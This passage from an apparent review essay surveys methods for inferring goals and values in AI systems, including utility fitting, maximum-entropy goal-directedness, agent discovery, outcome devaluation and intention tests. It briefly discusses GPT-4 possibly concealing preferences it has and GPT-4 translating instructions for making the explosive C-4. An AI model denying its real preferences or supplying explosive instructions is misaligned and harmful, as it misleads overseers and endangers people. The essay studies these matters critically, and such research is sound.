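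They scored each recovered reward on how well it separated the two kinds of text (AUC, where 1 is perfect) and on its distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale and constant (STARC, where 0 is perfect). These are their results for the maximum-entropy version:

| Method | AUC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra training on failures found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
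| Extra training on failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The variant without labels separates the texts best, and its reward is furthest from the true one. Patel and colleagues say in their discussion that it has the smallest distance, but their figures show the largest. One possible reason for the large distance is that each model supplies only one sampled completion, so the detoxified model's text must sometimes be the more toxic of the two. A correct measure of toxicity would rank such a pair in the opposite order to the one the method expects, so the method would push the learned reward away from the true one. Patel and colleagues prove that extra constraints from failures leave fewer rewards to choose from, but the true reward need not be among them.

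A recovered reward can still be useful. When the team retrained an original model with a reward from the failure-aware method, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for the standard method's reward and 4% for the real classifier. But even a perfect recovery would only reconstruct the training objective. The recovered reward, R, is a separate small network that scores finished texts, and the method doesn't test whether the detoxified model represents toxicity while generating text.

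Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, instead took the form of the objective from psychology. In their test, someone asks a speaker how a cake tasted. The speaker thinks it deserves, say, two stars out of five, and must choose among eight descriptions, four adjectives and their negations. The model of polite speech they used, which other researchers had fitted to people, makes a description u more probable the higher its utility:

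U(u) = w₁ · information + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · presentation

Information measures how well a listener could infer the true rating, and kindness measures how good the listener should feel. Presentation measures how well the choice of description conveys the mixture of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The researchers also asked each language model which descriptions were true of which ratings, so that they would not mistake an unusual interpretation of "not terrible" for a difference in values.

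The fitted numbers varied sensibly with the model and its instructions. Among commercial models, the versions that reasoned before answering projected more honesty, by about 0.2 on a scale from all kindness (0) to all information (1). Instructions to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted the weights in the expected directions, and more sharply than the same instructions shift people's. In open models, most of the change during preference training came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training algorithm.

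The weights are therefore a useful summary, but only of a trade-off among three utilities that Murthy and colleagues chose in advance. They concede that these may not be the goals that best describe a language model. On held-out data, the fitted weights had an error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Random weights are an easy baseline to beat, and the comparison doesn't show that three other utilities would have done worse.

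### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious claim in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each question in both orders and usually repeated it ten times.

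To turn the answers into a scale they used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x). Then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

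Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

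Consistent answers alone show only that a model orders outcomes along a scale, which might measure what the model would pursue or what it expects a decent assistant to say. A well-informed model asked which of two cities is larger would also avoid cycles, and a Thurstonian fit to its answers would recover something like population. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as various politicians, and fitted utilities to each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. So a single set of weights can produce quite different rankings, depending on the character the prompt asks for. The character a model plays by default may still matter a great deal, but only if its ranking guides what the model does.

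Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations that its description produced. In larger models, utilities obtained this way predicted the choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly. The activations therefore contain the information needed to rank the outcomes. But the team did not test whether altering that information would change the choices, and Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with verb tense showed that probes can find information a network does not need for its task.

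Free-text answers are more relevant to whether the utilities guide anything. The team asked, for instance, which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The team also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with held-out votes rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of its free-text answers that matched its own top-ranked option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. If the new ranking differed from the old one on those questions, the free-text answers must have largely changed to match it. That would be some evidence that the ranking and the answers have a common source, although both still record only what the model says it would choose.

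The most criticised result concerns the value of lives. For each country, the team fitted a curve U(N) = a · ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A slight preference for one country therefore produces a large exchange rate if a is small, that is, if utility rises little with the number of people saved.

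### How stable the choices are

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They averaged the ratings and did not fit curves, so they reproduced the finding that GPT-4o ranks the countries, but not the exchange rates.

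GPT-4o may be indifferent between the countries, in which case the forced choice only exposes a trivial way of breaking ties. Or it may rank them and have been trained to deny this whenever it can. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and remark that the model may deny such a preference if asked outright. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because either the forced choice or the denial can be treated as the preference and the other as the distortion. More answers of the same kind won't settle which reading is correct.

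Mazeika and colleagues had allowed for indifference by averaging each model's answers over both orders of the options. A model with no clear preference often answers "A" whichever option comes first, or always "B", and the averaging counts this as an even split. It markedly improved the fit for many models, which supports their reading of such answers as indifference. They also translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation, wording and labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it remained highly correlated across these variations. But all the variations kept the forced choice between two options, which is the feature that mattered in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Khan and colleagues also found that, on survey questions about values, reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of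 words often moved the answers of five leading models by more than the typical difference between countries in human answers.

Exchange rates require the sizes of utility differences to be meaningful, which a consistent ranking doesn't guarantee. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested language models' numerical judgments about what a person would pay. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, $10 should compensate them for swapping the first for the second. The models' answers broke such rules so badly that no single utility function could summarise them. Because these judgments were about other people's preferences, the results cast doubt on the method more than on any values the models themselves may have.

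In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) accepted that the rankings are stable and asked whether they motivate anything. They fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven newer models and predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave each model a writing task, presented as a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Language-model judges compared the entries without seeing the promises.

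Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The models could write better when simply urged to do well. Those entries won 76.8% of comparisons, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models could also respond to consequences, since entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no cause attached. Larger differences in utility didn't produce an advantage for the preferred outcome, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

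This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't act as incentives for writing well, but weaker evidence that they have no influence at all. A person may prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it, and a model may not treat the sponsor's promise as real. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, with mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in an agentic task depends on who will receive the resulting donation. A utility fitted to forced choices may therefore predict what a model recommends or how long it keeps working without predicting how well it writes.

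## Better prediction and shorter description as the test of a goal

An observer can fit an objective to any policy, or even to a bottle cap, so a successful fit is little evidence by itself that a system has a goal. According to one proposal, an attributed goal is real to the extent that it predicts behaviour more accurately, or describes it more briefly, than rival descriptions do.

### Patterns that shorten a description

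In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) developed the idea with pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars. A program then adds random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter description states the rule for the bars and lists the exceptions. If nine dots are wrong, their positions take 10 bits each, or 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, even the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, and if half are wrong, the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

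This rule prevents a description from counting as short merely because the thing described has been given a short name. Someone could name six pictures A to F and transmit any of them with a single letter, but a scheme with a name for every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures. The objective that gives 1 for whatever a system does and 0 for anything else fails for the same reason, since stating it requires listing what the system does.

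Describing a system by its goals can save far more work than describing a pattern as bars. Dennett's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer predicting its next configuration cell by cell would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who knows how the cells encode chess moves could instead work out White's best move and predict that the program will play it. This prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it takes very little work.

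The same data can contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines two people who both make money betting on the next dot, one with a simple rule that often fails and the other with a complicated rule that fails less often. Mini and colleagues' maze network can likewise be described by a simple rule, "it goes to the cheese" (right about 71% of the time), or by a more complicated one that also uses distances (about 82%). Over 5,000 mazes, an efficient list of exceptions is about 940 bits shorter for the second rule than for the first, which saves far more than the few coefficients take to state. Over ten mazes, the list would be only about two bits shorter, so the simpler rule would give the shorter description.

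McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that such criteria cannot separate real patterns from spurious ones, since anyone can split data into a pattern and a remainder in endlessly many ways. Oceanographers, for example, find three kinds of pattern in the same measurements of sea level. They attribute an ellipsoid to the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys to uneven gravity, and local variations to tides and winds. Requiring compression excludes most splits, because an arbitrary pattern usually leaves a remainder as long as the original data. But each of the oceanographers' patterns has its own cause, so even if one of them gives the shortest description, the others aren't spurious.

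Usefulness can also mean more than brevity. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) counts a pattern as real if theories that include it explain and predict well. Fluids are real by this standard, even though a description of the individual atoms doesn't include them.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the proposal into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which has a goal and is assumed to usually take the best action for reaching it.

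Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the difference. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues therefore allow that a purely reactive network may lend itself strongly to description as an agent. However, the short description predicts moves only when combined with something that can work out good Go moves, which would take much longer to describe.

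To compare the two kinds of description, they use Bayes' rule with equal odds at the start:

P(agent | moves) = M_agents / (M_agents + M_devices)

As in Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, M_agents is the probability of the observed moves averaged over candidate goals, and M_devices is their probability averaged over candidate devices. Both averages are weighted by prior plausibility. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to record something with probability p, so a higher probability corresponds to a shorter description. If one description makes the moves eight times as probable as another does, it is 3 bits shorter.

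Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it, which is a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four moves to each context, which gives 4²⁴ possible devices. Specifying one of them takes 48 bits, while specifying one of four goals takes 2 bits.

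Each prediction error makes a description longer. Suppose that both descriptions predict one move at each step, give it a probability of 90%, and split the remaining 10% evenly among the three other moves. A correctly predicted move then takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, to encode, and an error takes −log₂(0.1/3), or about 4.9 bits. A direct walk of twenty moves to the red balloon takes about 5 bits to describe as an agent's and about 51 bits to describe as a device's, even if some device fits it perfectly. The agent description stays shorter unless it makes at least ten more errors than the device description.

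In the experiments, the device description did not have to cover all 24 contexts in advance. It estimated how often each move occurred in each context, and so had a cost only for the contexts that the triangle met. A context that comes up six times, always with the same move, costs about 6.4 bits. The team also averaged over possible error rates instead of fixing one. These are their results, converted from natural logarithms to bits:

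| What the triangle does | Length as a device | Length as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 133 with a fixed goal, 44 if the goal may change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

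Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so the walk to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout walk to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because few simple reactions would have brought the triangle there. For the random walk, Bayes' rule gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But listing a hundred moves with four options each takes 200 bits, and neither description is shorter than that, so both fail Dennett's standard. The formula divides all the probability between agent and device, even when both describe the walk badly.

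The result also depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. The triangle that changed balloons looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change goals. Allowing for more kinds of device would matter just as much. The devices they used had no information about their own location or anything beyond the next square, while a trained maze network receives a picture of the whole maze. Outperforming those devices is therefore weak evidence against the idea that the mouse is moved by a mix of tendencies responding to cheese, corridors and corners across the picture. The agent description was also given a map and a method for finding the shortest route.

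### Why a universal prior does not settle it

Instead of choosing a set of devices by hand, an observer could consider every computable device and give each a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. Orseau and colleagues discuss this option, known as Solomonoff's prior. Its drawback is that the devices then include programs that contain a planner.

Suppose a goal takes ℓ bits to state and a general planner takes c bits. A program that combines the planner and the goal makes the same moves as the agent and is about ℓ + c bits long. The agent description is therefore at most about c bits shorter than the device description, however long the observer watches.

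Conversely, if a goal can be any computable reward, any deterministic device can be described as an agent with a goal. An agent rewarded only for the moves the device would make behaves exactly like it, and, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, its description is only a few instructions longer. So neither kind of description can be shorter than the other by more than a constant, which depends on the programming language.

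The constant may still be large. With a planner of 1,000 bits, the odds in favour of an agent could reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. But in a language with a built-in planning command, the same behaviour would give an agent almost no advantage, and observing more of it would not change that.

Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalises computing time, so that a device containing a planner is penalised for the time the planner takes to run. They note that if agents can plan without a penalty, everything may look like an agent, and they propose doubling the penalty for stating a goal to compensate. This correction is reasonable, but a different factor would reverse the result in some close cases, and we can't tell from the behaviour which factor is right.

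### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues treat all wrong moves as equally likely. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, expect costly mistakes to be rarer. Their measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that a policy pursues a given utility function, compared with guessing evenly among the available actions. One calculates it as follows:

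1. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β · utility), as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The number β sets how competent the policy is.
2. Among these policies, choose the one that best predicts the actual behaviour.
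3. Subtract the score of an even guess.

For a policy π and a utility function U, this gives

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where π_β is the model policy with competence β, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and E is the average over what π actually does.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting β is ln 2, since e^β is then 2, e^(−β) is 0.5, and the model gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for an even guess, so the MEG is the difference,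 0.19. If the mouse always reaches the cheese, the model predicts every move with certainty and the MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or one bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

Because MEG uses whichever β fits best, doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, but MEG can still give the same score to utility functions that reward different things. Suppose the cheese is always in the corner, and the mouse always takes the turn that leads there. The mouse scores 0.69 whether the utility function rewards cheese or reaching the corner. More generally, if a policy is the only optimal one for each of two utility functions, it gets the maximum score on both.

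Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy's actions affect an outcome T only through an earlier outcome S, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. If the mouse can eat only by reaching the cheese's square, its moves support the claim that it wants to reach that square at least as strongly as the claim that it wants to eat.

The best-scoring goal can differ from the one used to construct the policy. In CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for goal regions of one, two, three and four squares. The policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 for their own rewards. The researchers then used a small neural network to search for the best-scoring utility function for each policy, and these scores stayed between about 32 and 35.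 When the goal region was wide, the policy always headed for the nearest part of it, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the reward it was optimal for.

An agent can also get a low MEG score because its mistakes differ from the kind the measure assumes. In another CliffWorld experiment, a policy that made a random move 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the environment's reward. This is probably because disastrous moves are the least likely under MEG's model, whereas the policy's random moves were as common beside a cliff as anywhere else.

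### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on odd cases, such as a maze with no cheese in it. Every way of walking through that maze, including wandering at random, is equally optimal for getting cheese. They object that the definition therefore counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

MacDermott and colleagues had already answered this by proving that a policy has a MEG of 0 for a utility function if its decisions have no causal influence on anything the function depends on. In that case all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is an even guess, so the score is the difference between an even guess and itself, which is 0. The same holds for the stone in another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, which is described as craving cheese but cannot move.

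Rajcic and Søgaard respond that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in such a maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. This objection fails because the score they share is the lowest on the scale. MEG measures how much a goal improves predictions, and in this maze the goal doesn't improve any.

The next example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's move arguably does cause its arrival in the hole, so it is less clear that the condition on causal influence applies. Rajcic and Søgaard think this depends on how one formalises the case. But MEG gives a sensible result without the condition. If only ending up in the hole matters, both moves have the same expected utility, so the most random policy is again an even guess and the score is 0. If arriving sooner is better and one way is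 shorter, the moves differ in utility, and a mouse that always takes the shorter way gets a positive score.

In a harder example, two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and one walks away. The other's best move depends on whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. To predict what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, the observer has to solve a game in which each mouse reasons about the other, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit because many language-model agents deal with people and other agents who adapt to them.

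MacDermott and colleagues stress that the choice of variables limits what MEG can show. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A policy may also strongly pursue an outcome missing from the chosen variables, and its score will then be misleadingly low. They recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score does not show that a goal is absent.

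### From behaviour to activations

When a goal shortens the description of a policy's behaviour, the behaviour has a regularity that an observer can use for prediction, at least while conditions stay similar. The goal is then a well-supported descriptive objective, but this leaves open how the network produces the regularity. A second set of Dennett's pictures illustrates the gap. The program that made them scattered black dots around five centres, then repeatedly chose a small window at random and gave all its dots the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step in the program specified ten black dots followed by ten white ones. Some edges fall a dot or two out of place, so a close look can distinguish these pictures from the first set. Dennett thinks one may still reasonably call both sets bars and ignore how they arose. That is fair for predicting the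 dots, but anyone who wants to move the bars by editing the program needs to know how it produces them.

Including the network's activations in the data would narrow the possibilities. The planner and the table of moves from the start make identical moves in the training mazes, but the planner also writes a number on each square it reaches. Each number is that square's distance from the cheese, so stating this rule once greatly shortens a record of what the planner computes, but does not shorten a record of the table's lookups in the same way.

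Nobody knows beforehand which of a trained network's activations represent distances, if any do. An observer needs a rule for translating activations into distances and has to count that rule as part of the description's total length. Otherwise, a sufficiently elaborate rule could produce distances from almost any network by calculating them itself.

MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden activations as input. This might help when a network represents the world differently from the observer. For example, if a mouse mistakes yellow gems for cheese, a goal defined by the network's cheese-detecting activations should predict the mouse's moves better than one defined by real cheese.

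Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried a measure that can use activations. It compares the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it with the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random. In small artificial environments, the feature that best separated the two kinds of policy was how often they stayed where they were, which near-optimal policies did less. For language models, Xu and Rivera used a looser analogue. They fine-tuned copies of a Llama model on mathematics problems, with a training signal on either one random token per text or every token, and trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations. The classifier also worked on models trained on different problems, and it gave intermediate scores to models trained on ten tokens per text. This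 shows that activations carry information about how sparse the training signal was, but not that a model has a goal.

Even a goal that shortens the combined description of a network's activations and moves may have no influence on the moves. The network could encode the distance to the cheese without using it, as Ravichander and colleagues' networks did with verb tense. The distance would then shorten the description of the activations, but erasing it from them would not change any move.

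## Whether behaviour would change if its consequences changed

An experimenter can test whether an outcome helps cause a behaviour by changing what the behaviour leads to. If a mouse turns left to get cheese, it should stop turning left once it can tell that the cheese is no longer there. Psychologists developed careful versions of this test with rats long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

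### Rats and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught one group to dislike the earned food and the other to dislike the free food. Experimenters usually do this by giving the rats an injection that makes them ill after they eat the food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again without giving them any food. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others. Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*.

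The final test has to take place without food, because a rat that pressed the lever and received food it disliked could learn from that to stop. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, namely that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. The second group controls for the possibility that acquiring any food aversion makes rats press less.

Psychologists call a response *goal-directed* if devaluing its outcome reduces it, and a *habit* if the animal keeps responding regardless. They attribute habits to a direct link between the situation and the response. Long practice can turn a goal-directed response into a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that about 360 rewarded lever presses can be enough. But Bouton's laboratory also trained rats that could earn food only while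 a 30-second tone was playing, and their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses. Pressing became a habit when every tone brought food rather than half of them. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their behaviour once the reward is predictable. A change of surroundings can make a habitual response goal-directed again, so a rat that keeps pressing may still know what the lever does.

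Overtraining has had much less effect on people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits this way. In some other studies, people ate one of two snacks until they were sick of it, and many still pressed the key that earned it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead of snacks and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Most of their 107 participants behaved in a goal-directed way, whether they had trained for one day or three. People who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to keep pressing. Continued pressing is therefore evidence of a habit only if the devaluation worked, and the same caution applies to networks.

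### Discovering agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug designed for the purpose, but under this definition it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

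Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Its decision D is whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its position X matches D with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30.

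Each of these variables also has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it gets its value. For D this is the mouse's decision rule, for X the chance of slipping, and for U the chance that the cheese is on the right. Suppose the experimenter changes the chance that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time, so an agent that wants cheese switches its decision rule from right to left. If the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, the rule should also switch, because choosing left is then the best way to end up on the right.

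A decision rule could also change for reasons unrelated to the cheese, so Kenton and colleagues add a check in which the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. An agent then has no reason to respond to the cheese's location, so any remaining response must have another cause. In a further check, the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of the mouse's position. If the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness could not separate means from ends in this way from the moves alone.

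In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments identify every decision and every utility correctly, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every intervention and that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable. MacDermott and colleagues object that the method does not determine which variables count as mechanisms. If one draws the same causal model without mechanism variables, the procedure no longer finds an agent.

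### What is allowed to adapt

The mouse in this example learns about the change and then settles on a new rule. A trained network may have no chance to do that. Kenton and colleagues call a change *pre-policy* if the system can take it into account when it selects its policy, and *post-policy* if the change comes after that.

Suppose a maze has a junction with a tunnel on each side, and each tunnel leads to the room on its own side. The cheese is in the left room. A very simple network ignores the picture of the maze and goes left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is its only weight. Training has raised this probability to 95%. Someone then crosses the tunnels underground, so that each leads to the room on the opposite side. The picture stays the same.

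If training continues with REINFORCE, a step size of 1 and a reward of 1 for cheese, going left earns no reward and so doesn't change the network. At first, the network goes right and finds the cheese in about one attempt in twenty. Each time it does, the update lowers z by the current probability of going left. That probability falls to 88% after the first success, and to 75%, 59% and 44% after the next three. With more training, the network will nearly always go right.

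So the network passes the test if training continues, even though it consists of one number and has no information about cheese. The training process and the network together adapted to the new consequences. Kenton and colleagues accept this result. They count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone rebuilt the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This is a reasonable way to study what training will produce, but it can't show that a trained network has an operative objective, because that requires a test in which the weights stay fixed.

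With fixed weights, the result depends on the network's inputs. The table compares the one-weight network with two hand-written programs: a reflex that takes the tunnel on the same side as the cheese, and a planner that traces the tunnels back from the cheese.

| Frozen policy | Cheese visibly moved to the right room | Tunnels visibly crossed, cheese on the left | Tunnels secretly crossed, cheese on the left |
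|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | Usually goes left and misses | Usually goes left and misses | Usually goes left and misses |
| Reflex | Goes right and finds it | Goes left and misses | Goes left and misses |
| Planner | Goes right and finds it | Goes right and finds it | Goes left and misses |

Crossing the tunnels in plain view distinguishes the planner from the reflex, because the cheese looks the same as before but each move has a different result, and only the planner adjusts. Moving the cheese does not distinguish them, because both respond to where it is. Crossing the tunnels in secret makes even the planner fail, because its predictions are still based on the old layout. Similarly, a rat that had never learned to dislike the food would go on pressing for it.

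A policy with memory could fail the secret test once and pass it on the next attempt, even with its weights frozen. The recurrent network that learned to choose between slot machines adapted in this way. Adapting at run time does not by itself mean that a network plans. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) found that transformers that learn from reward within their input matched neither standard planning nor standard model-free learning. The transformers stored intermediate computations and retrieved them at decision time.

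### Giving the outcome away

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, test whether an outcome is an agent's goal by asking whether the agent would act the same way if that outcome were guaranteed. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would stop watering them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

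To define *behavioural intention*, they describe a system by a function Γ that gives the policy it adopts in any version of its environment. Let M be the actual environment and π = Γ(M) the policy the system adopts there. Now fix an outcome Y, in a chosen set of circumstances W, at the value it would have had under π, whatever the system does. The system behaviourally intends that outcome if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W)

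Y can be a set of outcomes, since people often act for several reasons at once. Neither Y nor W may contain anything unnecessary, so Alice's car doesn't count as part of Bob's intentions.

*Subjective intention* depends instead on the agent's own beliefs and utility. The agent intends Y if, by its own reckoning, some alternative policy would be at least as good as π once Y was guaranteed, again with nothing unnecessary in Y or W. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions coincide under two conditions:

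- the system maximises expected utility under every possible intervention;
- it chooses π over the alternative only when π has strictly higher expected utility.

The second condition deals with ties. If the mouse will get the cheese whether it goes left or stays put, a mouse that wanted only cheese might still go left. The condition requires it to stay put unless going left gains it something. The first condition is much harder to meet because it excludes any system that sometimes fails to notice what has changed, which probably includes every existing network. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting it for the test to be useful.

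GPT-4, prompted to make the user say "banana", began dropping hints about yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. The apple serves the same purpose as the free food in the rat experiment, because it shows that mentioning just any fruit doesn't stop the hints. This is good evidence that GPT-4's replies depended on whether it had reached the goal in its prompt.

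In another of Ward and colleagues' cases, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. Any test that changes the consequences by adding words to a prompt has this problem.

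### Robots, shortcuts and prizes

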